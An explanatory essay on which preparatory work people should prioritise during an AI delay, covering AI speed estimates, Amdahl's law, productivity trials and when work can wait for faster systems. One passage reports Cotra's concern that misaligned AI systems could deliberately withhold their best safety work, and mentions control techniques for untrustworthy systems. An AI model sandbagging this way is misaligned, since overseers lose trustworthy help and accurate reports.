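# Which preparatory work humans should do first when AI systems think much faster than they do

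## The problem of limited human time during a delay

AI systems already do some intellectual work much faster than people, and a number of researchers expect this to be true of most intellectual work before long. Many of these researchers want a delay, a period in which a company, a government or a treaty holds back more capable AI while existing systems keep running. They worry that alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, needs more time than a race between developers allows.

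If existing AI systems keep running at high speed during a year's delay, each person gains one more year, while the systems gain the equivalent of centuries. Human time stays as scarce as before even though thinking becomes plentiful, so it matters a good deal which work people choose.

During a delay, people could do alignment research themselves or build the institutions that will have to make decisions later. They could also work on checking (establishing that a piece of AI output is correct and honest) or verification (establishing that the parties to an agreement on AI are keeping it). All of these tasks draw on the same limited hours, and often on the same few people.

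### One researcher and one AI instance

A full-time researcher works about 2,000 hours a year. An AI instance, meaning one running copy of a model, can work all 8,760 hours of the year. If it also thinks 50 times as fast as the researcher, it does 50 × 8,760 = 438,000 hours of human-equivalent work in a year, which would take the researcher about 219 years.

The 50 is an assumption that matches a figure in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published in April 2025. By September 2027 in the scenario, a leading company runs 300,000 copies of its best model at about 50 times human thinking speed, so each copy does about a year of thinking every week. The speed advantage (how many times faster an AI system does a given piece of thinking than a skilled person) will differ from task to task, so the table shows how the result changes with it.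 The last column is for one researcher who spends the entire working year reviewing the output of one instance.

| Speed advantage | Human-equivalent hours in a year | Working years | Researcher's time per AI hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,760 | 4.4 | 14 minutes |
| 10 | 87,600 | 44 | 82 seconds |
| 50 | 438,000 | 219 | 16 seconds |
| 10,000 | 87.6 million | 43,800 | 0.08 seconds |

Even at human speed, a single AI instance would complete more than four working years each calendar year, because it runs through nights and weekends. At 50 times human speed, 300,000 instances would complete about 66 million working years in the same time.

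If the researcher does something the instance could have done equally well, that adds 2,000 hours to 438,000, or less than half a percent, even with only one instance running. Human hours spent this way are close to wasted. They count for much more if they go to tasks that the AI systems cannot do, or cannot do soon enough, or that people must do themselves for the result to be worth anything. Most of the disagreement is over which tasks those are.

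The last column of the table shows why people can't check the AI systems' work by reading all of it. This problem appears quite early in the scenario *AI 2027*. When the company's model runs at about 30 times human speed, people need several days to double-check a day of its work. A few months later, the researchers work in shifts around the clock to keep up, and when they propose an idea, they often learn that the AI systems tested it three weeks ago and found it unpromising. Yet the scenario also supposes that removing the people would slow research by half. These are guesses presented as a story and shouldn't be treated as data, but they show how people could barely keep up with the research and still matter a lot to it.

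The sum is limited because it counts hours of thinking rather than results. An AI instance that must wait for an experiment, a construction project or an election gains little from its speed.

### A century of technology in a decade

The arithmetic gives little sense of what it would be like to govern a country or a company under these conditions. The best-known illustration is a thought experiment by MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), two researchers at the institute Forethought. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they ask the reader to imagine every discovery, invention and upheaval between 1925 and 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925.

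The first nonstop flight across the Pacific then takes place in late 1925, and people walk on the moon by the middle of 1929. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which really took thirteen days, is over in 31 hours. Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who talked his submarine's captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo, has less than an hour to do it.

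A tenfold speedup causes trouble when technology speeds up and people do not. If people also thought, argued and voted ten times faster, history would run the same course, only faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second version that is closer to the present subject. In it, the century keeps its full length and all its technology arrives on the usual dates, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of a waking day of sixteen hours and forty minutes. The amount of technology per waking hour is the same as in the first version. People have to make the same decisions with a tenth of the time to understand them.

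People would probably have made worse decisions if the missile crisis had been compressed into 31 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations and wrote afterwards that a decision within twenty-four hours would probably have been different and far riskier. This is one participant's opinion about something that did not happen.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's case that such a decade is coming rests on growth rates, not on the thought experiment. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. On the trends they describe, AI research effort would still grow at least 25-fold a year even after it had matched the human total. They expect this to cause an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems doing AI research, followed by a burst of new technology. They argue that human decision-making would struggle to keep up, even with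 very good AI advisers, because people would still have to absorb the advice and institutions would still have to act on it within their own schedules. They explicitly do not claim that fast progress would be worse than slow progress.

Delaying the next generation of AI systems gives people more waking hours to prepare before it arrives, but it doesn't reduce the output of the systems that already exist. If those systems can produce inventions and policy proposals at ten times the old rate, people will still be short of waking hours during the delay.

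### From fast minds to plans for a delay

The idea of a mind that differs from ours mainly in speed is older than any of these scenarios. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) called it "speed superintelligence". The forum editor Pablo, in *Speed superintelligence*, defines it as a system that does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example, reproduced in the blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), was a whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a brain. At 10,000 times biological speed, the emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. If a human friend drops a teacup, the fast mind can watch it fall towards the carpet for hours.

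*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an early online reading group on the book, compares speed with numbers using the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would. The example illustrates the difference between serial work, whose steps must follow one another so that extra workers do not shorten it, and parallel work, which can be split among many workers or AI copies. Fast AI systems have both advantages, since adding copies speeds up parallel work and thinking faster shortens even a long serial chain of reasoning. Neither shortens a lag, which is the least calendar time a task needs however fast anyone thinks, such as a construction period or a term of office.

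Bostrom's passage describes the world as the fast mind sees it. About a decade passed before anyone wrote much about the limited time of people on the slow side, like the friend with the teacup. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse asked which problems people can leave to later AI systems. They give the example of searching by hand for new drugs. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching today will make a difference only until it does. Such work is deferrable, meaning that later systems could do it soon enough and well enough that people gain little by doing it now.

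In October 2025, two other writers approached the question as a matter of planning. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, sorted strategies by how much time each would gain. In an interview recorded that month with Rob Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra discussed what she called "crunch time", the period when AI systems are rapidly speeding up AI research but people have not yet lost control of them. She proposed redirecting a large share of AI labour from improving AI to protective work such as alignment and biodefence. She pointed out that this also answers what to do during a pause.

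In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized its advice as slowing everything down. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, and much of it is about how people and AI systems use the ten years.

### Four situations

Writers on this subject often use "pause" or "slowdown" to mean different things. Four situations need to be distinguished because they differ in how much machine thinking is available, how long it lasts, and whether better systems arrive during that time.

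Before the speedup, AI systems help with research but do not yet drive it, and human hours are still the main input. This period is not strictly a delay. Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a plan for a single responsible developer, ends this period when AI makes the developer's software research more than three times faster. Until then, he argues, the developer should put most of its safety resources into preparation: raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to elicit safety research from AI systems, and preparing very strong security. Cotra advises using the same period to specialise in whatever will be hardest for AI systems later. Her example is stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines, which takes a long time however good the plan is.

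A lead is the number of months or years by which one developer or country is ahead of the next. A company with a lead can stop racing for that long and use the time for safety. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates that a leading company would have two to nine months to use this way, or one to three years if the US government intervenes to secure more. Two months gives each human researcher only about 330 working hours. One AI instance running around the clock at 50 times human speed would do more than 36 working years of work in the same period. Rivals would be catching up throughout, and Cotra suspects that this pressure would leave too few resources for safety work. She guesses that a company with 100,000 human-equivalents of AI labour might assign 100 of them to it.

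If training halts but existing models remain available in large numbers, the quality of machine labour is roughly fixed. Until the halt ends, people cannot leave a problem to a better system that will arrive next year, only to more hours of the present ones. Partly for this reason, Cotra would rather not treat the choice as all or nothing. She would sometimes advance capabilities a little further, steering them towards something like biodefence, and she thinks raising them gradually over ten years is safer than stopping for ten years and then making a large jump.

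**A slowdown by treaty.** Governments agree on a ceiling for AI capability and raise it together. This is the longest of the four situations, lasting about a decade in both Greenblatt's most ambitious plan and *AI 2040*, or roughly 20,000 working hours per researcher. It is also the only one that depends on verification from the start. The AI workforce improves as the ceiling rises, so waiting for better help makes more sense than during a halt. The situations can follow one another or overlap. Scott Alexander, who contributed to *AI 2040*, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the governments in the scenario raise the ceiling until the mid-2030s and then stop at systems on the level of top human experts. Those systems work on alignment until the handoff, when people let AI systems direct further AI development and safety work.

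### What the question takes for granted

Human time becomes a constraint if AI systems do useful thinking much faster than people and somebody is willing to delay the next systems. This is a weaker premise than that superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. Some people still reject the whole subject, such as the journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Lee found *AI 2040* so implausible that he did not know where to begin, and he attributed this to a gulf between people who think superintelligence would be close to all-powerful and people who do not. His doubt is relevant to whether anyone would agree to a delay. Mowshowitz disagrees with him about superintelligence but accepts that anyone who thinks it is far off should oppose a slowdown that requires large sacrifices.

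Among people who do expect superintelligence, the harder doubts concern how quickly AI will improve and which skills it will have. Cotra's plan needs at least six months to a year in which AI systems are very useful but still controllable. If a system went from ordinary to vastly superhuman in days or weeks, people would probably notice too late to carry out the plan. She also worries about systems that are brilliant at AI research but poor at everything else. Wiblin objected that such a narrow system is not very dangerous in itself. Cotra replied that it might find a design for a general system, and people would have had no useful help in the meantime.

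The AI systems also might not cooperate. Cotra thinks misaligned systems could help with AI research while deliberately withholding their best work on safety, though she doesn't consider this the most likely way for things to go wrong. She is fairly optimistic that control techniques, which are safeguards designed to work even if the system is untrustworthy, would still get useful work out of early systems. If they did not, a long delay would still give people calendar time, but they would have to do the safety work without AI help.

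## How much faster AI systems think, and what speed does not shorten

*AI 2027* assumes a speed advantage of 50. This figure is hard to compare with existing systems because people who call AI fast may mean the clock rate of a processor, the total output of many copies, or the serial speed of one AI instance, which is how quickly it works through a single chain of reasoning. Only serial speed determines how soon one long piece of thinking ends.

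### Why clock rate misleads

Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argues that comparing a processor's clock speed with the firing rate of synapses is a sloppy way to measure how much faster AI thinks, because a tick of the clock does not complete any useful step of thought. The clock in a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most language models, ticks about a billion times a second, while synapses in the brain typically fire 1 to 100 times a second. The comparison would therefore give AI at least a ten-million-fold speed advantage.

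A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, it passes numbers through all its layers in order, and each layer multiplies large tables of numbers called matrices. Erdil adds up the delays on the A100, an Nvidia chip. The quickest possible matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, which is already more than 6,000 ticks. One that makes good use of the chip needs about 100 microseconds. A typical large model has around 100 layers, with at least two multiplications in each that must follow one another:

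100 layers × 2 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

That is 50 tokens a second. In the discussion under the post, Erdil converts this to roughly 20 words a second, against perhaps one word a second for a person typing quickly, which reduces the speed advantage from ten million times to about 20 times.

The same chip can serve many requests during those 20 milliseconds, so a thousand copies at this speed together write 50,000 tokens a second. But they finish a serial task, such as a long proof, no sooner than one copy would.

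Erdil's conclusion that models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense seems too strong, since they wrote a competent paragraph many times faster than a person could. But his critics also went too far when they replied that AI is far faster than people at every task it can do at all. Erdil's counterexample is that in 1997, a chess program on an ordinary computer needed far more thinking time than the top human players to match them. A system that has to search for a long time to produce good work may be slower than a person. Language models also trade quality for speed, since a model with fewer layers writes faster but worse.

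### Serving speeds in 2026

Standard speeds have hardly moved from Erdil's 50 tokens a second. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 runs at 52.8, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. In *Claude Fable 5.1*, the independent tester Artificial Analysis reports 62 for that model, with a range of 55 to 69 depending on the setting. Anthropic says the model's November successor is up to 30% faster, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Models have become much more capable in the meantime, so most of the progress has gone into better answers rather than faster ones.

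Customers can now buy speed without switching to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers a fast mode with up to 2.5 times the speed for double the price. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service running GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times its standard speed. At 750 tokens a second, each token takes 1.3 milliseconds, a fifteenth of Erdil's figure.

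Erdil's calculation was for graphics processors, but this service runs on chips from Cerebras, which makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer. Cerebras attributes their speed to removing the delays of fetching data from memory and passing it between processors. Smaller models run faster still. NVIDIA reports a median of 3,431 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on its Groq 3 LPX hardware, as measured by Artificial Analysis.

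The last column of this table uses Erdil's rough conversion of 50 tokens to 20 words, and his typist at one word a second.

| System | Tokens per second | Time per token | Multiple of typing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's estimate | 50 | 20 ms | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, standard | 62 | 16 ms | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 750 | 1.3 ms | 300 |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 0.3 ms | 1,370 |

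A system must write 125 tokens a second to be 50 times as fast as the typist, and some commercial services already exceed that. So the assumption in *AI 2027* is not outlandish as far as hardware goes. But typing speed is only a rough measure of thinking speed, because models often write out a lot of reasoning before they answer, while an experienced person may see at once which approach is hopeless. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 110 million tokens to complete the nine evaluations in Artificial Analysis' index, and a single instance would need about 20 days to write that many. The speed advantage on a hard research problem is therefore smaller than the last column suggests, but nobody has measured well how much smaller.

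### Amdahl's law

Even a very fast AI instance works on projects with slow parts. The standard way to calculate how much these parts limit the overall speedup is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in the 1960s to show the limits of adding processors to a computer.

Take a project that used to last one unit of time. AI speeds up a share *p* of it by a factor *s*, and the remaining share, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before. The project now lasts (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives the overall speedup:

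S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes 90% of a project 50 times faster, then S = 1 / (0.1 + 0.018), or about 8.5. A twelve-month project would finish in about six weeks. The accelerated work would take less than one of those weeks, and the tenth that AI doesn't speed up would take the other five. As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero and S approaches, but never exceeds, 1 / (1 − *p*), which here is 10.

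The table compares three projects, using shares of calendar time invented for illustration. In the experiment-heavy project, perhaps one in biology, growing cells and taking measurements takes up 70% of the time. In the theoretical project, 2% of the time is spent on conversations with colleagues and the rest on thinking.

| Project | Share accelerated | s = 10 | s = 50 | s = 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
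| Experiment-heavy | 30% | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Mixed | 90% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Theoretical | 98% | 8.5 | 25 | 48 | 50 |

The biologists get almost all the possible benefit from the first tenfold speedup, while the theorists keep benefiting as AI systems get much faster than that. When AI works ten times faster than humans, cutting the slow part of a project from 10% to 2% makes the whole project about 8.5 times faster than it would be without AI. Keeping the slow part at 10% and making the AI five times faster gives the same result.

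Writing code makes up 25–35% of the work of developing software, according to Dubach (2026). By Amdahl's law, doubling the speed of coding alone would make the whole process 14–21% faster. Even instant coding would make it only about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast.

The formula's weakness is that it treats the division of the work as fixed. A team with plentiful analysis might run one well-chosen experiment where it would once have run five, which shrinks the slow part. Some apparent waiting is also slow computing. OpenAI describes researchers who used to launch a batch of experiments overnight and read the results in the morning, and who now expect to fit several rounds into a working day. The slow part can also grow if fast systems produce more material for people to judge.

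### Tasks that keep their lag

Physical experiments are the clearest example of work that faster thinking does not shorten. A medical trial that measures five-year survival takes five years, no matter who designs it. A commenter on Erdil's post who works on AI chips argues that a robot's controller may react a million times faster than a person, but its arm and camera cannot operate that fast. He expects the physical world to limit research and development at speedups far below a millionfold.

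AI research also includes physical experiments. Training a large model to test an idea can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and faster thinking does not increase the number of chips available.

Construction also has a lag, though a more flexible one. Engineers conventionally test the strength of concrete 28 days after pouring it, and a chip factory or power station takes years to build. Better planning and more crews can remove some of that time, but not all of it, because some steps must come before others, such as the walls before the roof.

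Human learning is harder to speed up. A person reads about 250 words a minute, so a 100,000-word report takes nearly seven hours to read. At the Ultrafast speed in the table, an AI instance could write it in under six minutes. A good summary saves reading time, but it isn't enough for someone who has to defend a decision in public or run an agency for ten years.

Elections happen on dates set by law. Americans choose a president every four years and a House of Representatives every two, and changing those dates would take a long political process. In treaty negotiations, AI systems could draft text and work out each side's options in minutes, which might save months. But delegates would still have to consult their governments, and the governments would have to persuade their legislatures. The American and Russian presidents signed the completed New START arms treaty in April 2010, and it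 came into force in February 2011. Ratification took those ten months, and quicker drafting would not have shortened it.

Many lags can run at the same time, so ten five-year trials that start together all finish in five years. But a trial that starts two years late will finish two years late, no matter how capable AI systems have become by then.

### What trials and surveys have measured

How much faster does AI make real research and engineering? Most of the measurements come from software, where records are good.

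The early results disagreed. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) compares several of them. In a laboratory experiment, programmers with an AI assistant finished a small, well-defined task 55.8% faster. Field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large firm found that AI increased the number of completed tasks by 26%, with the largest gains among less experienced developers. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had predicted a speedup of 20–24%.

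Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* records that the developers in that trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Those models are now many generations old. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks with AI took 18% less time among the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more).

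METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to join because they would have to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed the tasks where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made their hours hard to count.

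Surveys give higher figures. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, about half of whom regularly used the coding tool Claude Code, how much AI helped them. The median answers were that AI made their tasks three times faster but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. These figures can differ because a researcher may now spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, but that doesn't matter much to the project. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perception and reality, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined the responses of the seven people who claimed gains in value of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could see the public output of two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating.

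Anthropic reported a productivity gain of about four times among its technical staff when it announced the model Claude Mythos Preview. METR notes that the figure came from a Slack poll of 130 people. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts the figure, and its main objection is that nobody outside the company knows what the question meant. If it meant that staff finish their present tasks four times faster, the figure could be true but not very important. The post prefers to measure "serial labor acceleration", which is how many times faster everyone at the company would have to work without AI for the company to be as well off as it is with AI. Its guess is about 1.55. It considers such a speedup much more useful than multiplying the number of staff.

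Measures of code output suggest larger speedups. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. In METR's *Notes* in July 2026, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Epoch AI, a research group, studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex. It asked language models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. On 8% of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026, the estimates came to more than 24 hours of work, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would build less, or build differently.

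More code also brings more work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs and incidents all grew several times faster than those gains. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites a study in which an early speed gain came with a lasting rise in code complexity.

Estimates meant to measure value rather than activity mostly fall between about 1.4 and 2. None of them covers the models released in November 2026, so the current figure is probably higher. It is still far below 50, even though the systems write at least 20 times as fast as people. Amdahl's law explains part of the gap, and another part is that AI systems still did some of the work badly. METR found in March that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic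 tests on one well-known coding benchmark.

### From a research multiplier to a timeline

Forecasters turn speedups into dates with a research multiplier, which is how many months humans alone would need to match one month of AI-assisted research. At a multiplier of 25, one month brings about two years of progress at the human-only pace. If the multiplier changes, forecasters divide the time humans alone would need for each stage by the multiplier for that stage, then add up the results.

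In the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a superhuman coder makes AI research 5 times faster, a superhuman AI researcher 25 times, and a superintelligent AI researcher 250 times. The forecasters thought that people working without AI help would need between 1.5 and 10 years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher. If the multiplier climbs steadily from 5 to 25 during that period, the calendar time is about a tenth of the human time, or between two months and a year. The range is wide because the human-only estimate is a guess, and applying the multiplier doesn't make it more certain.

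The scenario includes bottlenecks, though critics sometimes write as if such forecasts ignored them. Its 300,000 copies at 50 times human speed amount to 15 million human-speed workers, yet they speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold, because the company lacks the computing power to test all their ideas. In *AI 2040*, a high multiplier does not imply an early date, because the governments cap capability and developers may not use the faster research to build systems above the cap.

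The severity of the bottleneck depends on how far thinking can substitute for computing power. Redwood Research offers a formula in which progress in AI research and development equals labour speed to the power 0.55 times computing power for experiments to the power 0.45. If staff work four times as fast with the same computing power, research goes about 2.15 times as fast (4^0.55). Roughly a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster labour does not accelerate, so overall progress speeds up by a factor of about 1.75. In this formula, extra labour always helps, but each addition helps less than the one before.

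Amdahl's law gives a very different result at high speeds if the same 55% of research is labour and the other 45% is waiting for experiments that nothing can replace. The table shows how much faster research goes under each assumption if computing power stays constant.

| Labour speed | Redwood's formula | Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| No limit | No limit | 2.2 |

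At the speedup that Redwood Research thinks Anthropic has today, the two differ by about 2%, which is too little for any survey or trial to detect. Present data therefore can't settle whether bottlenecks will cap the multiplier, because that question is about conditions nobody has observed yet.

People who expect a low cap point out that ideas that work in small models do not always work in large ones, so someone has to run the large experiment, and the number of chips is fixed in the short term. People who expect a high multiplier reply that researchers adapt to scarcity, and that with abundant thought they can choose experiments better and learn more from small ones. Both arguments seem partly right, which is a reason to doubt the extreme rows of the table more than the middle ones. Redwood Research trusts its own formula only for increases below about 30-fold.

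Another objection is that producing better models involves many activities that have little to do with machine learning, and AI systems will be poor at some of them for a while. Defenders of the large multipliers answer that a superhuman AI researcher is by definition better than the best people at the entire job, so no weak skill would hold it back. That is true, but a milestone that requires so much may take longer to reach than the forecast allows.

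These disagreements affect how companies judge their own position. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a warning threshold, and in July 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross it. For Mythos Preview, it had estimated that a doubling would need a productivity gain roughly ten times what it observed, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research thinks a fivefold gain would be enough, and it reads the AI Futures Project's model as requiring about eightfold. Redwood's formula would give Anthropic's answer only if the exponent on labour were about 0.25 instead of 0.55, which is below Redwood's plausible range of 0.3 to 0.7.

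If Redwood Research came to believe that the fourfold gain was real, it would shorten its median estimate for fully automated coding from four years away to about 1.3. It would do so mostly because a gain that large would show that AI systems were already much closer to doing the whole job than it had thought, and only a little because research would go faster.

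## Which work can wait for faster systems

If AI systems will soon do a piece of research many times faster than people, starting it early may gain very little. Other work is much less valuable if it is delayed. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote an early analysis of this difference in 2014 for the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford. He asked whether an hour of work against existential risks (threats that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) is worth more now or decades later.

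### Five effects of timing

Ord gives one main reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help against it. He imagines someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the biggest risk, that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done her work anyway. In any of these cases she would have achieved more by starting later, though she could not have known this beforehand.

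The other four effects favour an early start. Course setting means working out which direction an effort should take and switching to it. Ord's example is a movement that builds up specialists in one particular risk when it should be building up generalists. The sooner someone notices, the less effort the movement wastes. Self-improvement means a lasting gain in ability. A degree is worth taking early in a career because there are more years left to use it, and an organisation that becomes more efficient early also benefits for longer.

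Growth means using work now to produce more work later. Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people early in a movement's life could produce a hundred hours of work later, though he warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. Serial depth is the need to start early enough on work whose steps must happen in order, such as building a skyscraper one storey at a time. Ord was least sure of this effect, and the business examples he knew of suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most.

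Ord guessed that specific research might have less than a tenth of the value if people did it early rather than later, while early work on growth or on finding a better direction might have ten times as much value as later work. He made these guesses when the danger looked distant. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. He therefore recommended a decade with more work on direction, ability and growth, followed by a greater focus on specific research.

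That decade has passed. By Ord's reasoning, the balance has moved towards specific research, because people can now study systems much closer to the ones they worry about and growth has fewer years to compound. A recruiting drive that takes five years to double the number of alignment researchers is little help if the delay lasts only one year. Ord also accepted some early research if it showed whether a risk was credible or drew other academics to the subject.

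He mentions only in passing that later workers may have better tools. If those workers are AI systems that think 50 times faster than humans, this becomes a major reason to wait, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of what is lost by waiting.

### The waiting calculation

Astronomers have studied a version of this problem. A large simulation could take years to run, and computers were improving so quickly that a team that waited to buy its machine might finish before one that started immediately. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) calculates how long such a team should wait. The paper is partly a joke, but the mathematics is sound.

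They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a job needs N months on today's machine and the team waits s months before buying, the job finishes after

s + N × 2^(−s/18) months

The first term is the wait and the second is the running time on the faster machine. Waiting gets the job done sooner only if it would take more than about 26 months on today's machine. For a 41.2-month job, the best plan is to wait a year, buy a new computer and run the job for 26 months. This finishes the job about three months earlier than starting at once.

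The astronomers buy one computer and keep it, so an early start leaves them with a slow machine. Research during a delay is different, because someone who starts a task today can hand the unfinished part to an AI system when a good enough one arrives. Waiting therefore never finishes the task sooner, but it frees people to do something else in the meantime, and the task is finished nearly as early.

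Suppose a task would take one person 10 years, and in 2 years an AI system will be able to do it 50 times faster.

Waiting: 2 + 10/50 = 2.2 years

Starting now: 2 + (10 − 2)/50 = 2.16 years

The person who starts now does two years of the work, and the AI system does the remaining eight years' worth in about 58 days. The two years of human effort bring the result forward by about two weeks.

The gain is the time spent divided by the speedup, here two years divided by 50, or about two weeks. It is the same for any task too big to finish before the AI system arrives, even one that would take a person a hundred years. But a person can finish a one-year task a full year before the system exists. So a short task is worth doing now if people need the result soon, even if AI will later be very good at it.

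The speedup in this calculation must be for the whole task, and that speedup can be much smaller than AI's speed advantage in thinking. The table keeps the two-year wait and varies the other values. In the third and fourth rows, one of the ten years is work that AI cannot speed up, such as growing cells.

| Task | Finish if people wait | Finish if they start now | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years of thinking, 50 times faster with AI | 2.2 years | 2.16 years | 2 weeks |
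| 10 years of work, 1.5 times faster with AI | 8.7 years | 7.3 years | 16 months |
| 9 years at 50 times, 1 slow year, mixed evenly | 3.2 years | 2.9 years | 12 weeks |
| The same, with the slow year first | 3.2 years | 2.2 years | 1 year |
| A 3-year lag that can begin at once | 5 years | 3 years | 2 years |
| 10 years of thinking, then a 3-year lag | 5.2 years | 5.16 years | 2 weeks |

The better estimates suggest that AI today gives a speedup of about 1.5, and at that level an early start keeps most of its value. The case for waiting therefore depends on how fast people expect AI to become.

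Waiting loses more time when a task has a lag that faster systems can't shorten. If the lag is three years, people who start now finish in three years and people who wait two years finish in five, so starting now saves the full two years. But this works only if the lag can begin now. Builders can't start on a factory until somebody has designed it, and if AI will do the design 50 times faster, two years of designing by hand saves only two weeks. The best use of human time is therefore often a slow step that doesn't depend on the steps AI will speed up. In the example with cells, doing the slow year first saves about four times as much time as working through the project evenly.

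Early work is also worth more because real systems improve gradually. Suppose the speed of research doubled every 18 months, as Gottbrath and colleagues assumed for computers, and a team always switched to the newest system. A task that takes ten years at today's speed would then take about 45 months. If the team started 18 months later, it would finish about 49 months from now, so the earlier start would gain four months. With a single jump to 50 times human speed, the same 18-month head start would gain 11 days.

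All of this depends on forecasting correctly when an AI system will arrive and whether it can do the work well. One reason to start early is that the forecast may be wrong. If the system in the first example took 12 years to arrive instead of 2, the person who started now would finish after 10 years, and the person who waited would finish after 12.2.

### What an earlier answer is worth

Getting a result two weeks sooner may be worth two years of someone's work if the result is a vaccine in the middle of a pandemic, but for most results it isn't. Bostrom made this point in the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, which the mathematician Haggstrom quotes at length in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014). Bostrom opens the chapter with a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner could have done something important but didn't.

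He argues that a discovery is worth only as much as having the answer sooner. If somebody else would soon have solved the problem, the discoverer has brought the answer forward only slightly. That can still be very valuable if people use the result at once, or if important and urgent research builds on it. Otherwise, the best minds might leave the eternal questions of philosophy and mathematics to more competent successors and work on making sure those successors will exist. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 29*, his own priorities were strategic analysis and building up a capable group of supporters, which are close to Ord's course setting and growth.

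Haggstrom mostly agrees, but he noticed that Bostrom's measure gives a puzzling result when two groups make the same discovery at once. Two groups of mathematicians announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture, a well-known problem, on the same day. Suppose the proof would have taken another ten years without the two groups. On Bostrom's measure, each group's work was worthless because the other would have supplied the proof anyway, yet together they brought it forward by a decade. The same problem arises with AI systems if somebody has to assign the work to the system and everyone expects somebody else to assign it, but not if a system will do the work whatever anyone decides.

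A commenter under Haggstrom's post objected, more practically, that people rarely know when they will need a result. Google's early search ranking relied on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which was then about a century old. If mathematicians had found it fifty years later, nobody would have noticed, but two hundred years later would have been too late. Haggstrom replied that researchers have to judge what is urgent anyway, however badly, because otherwise they could not choose a problem. That seems right, but the difficulty is still a reason to distrust confident lists of what can wait.

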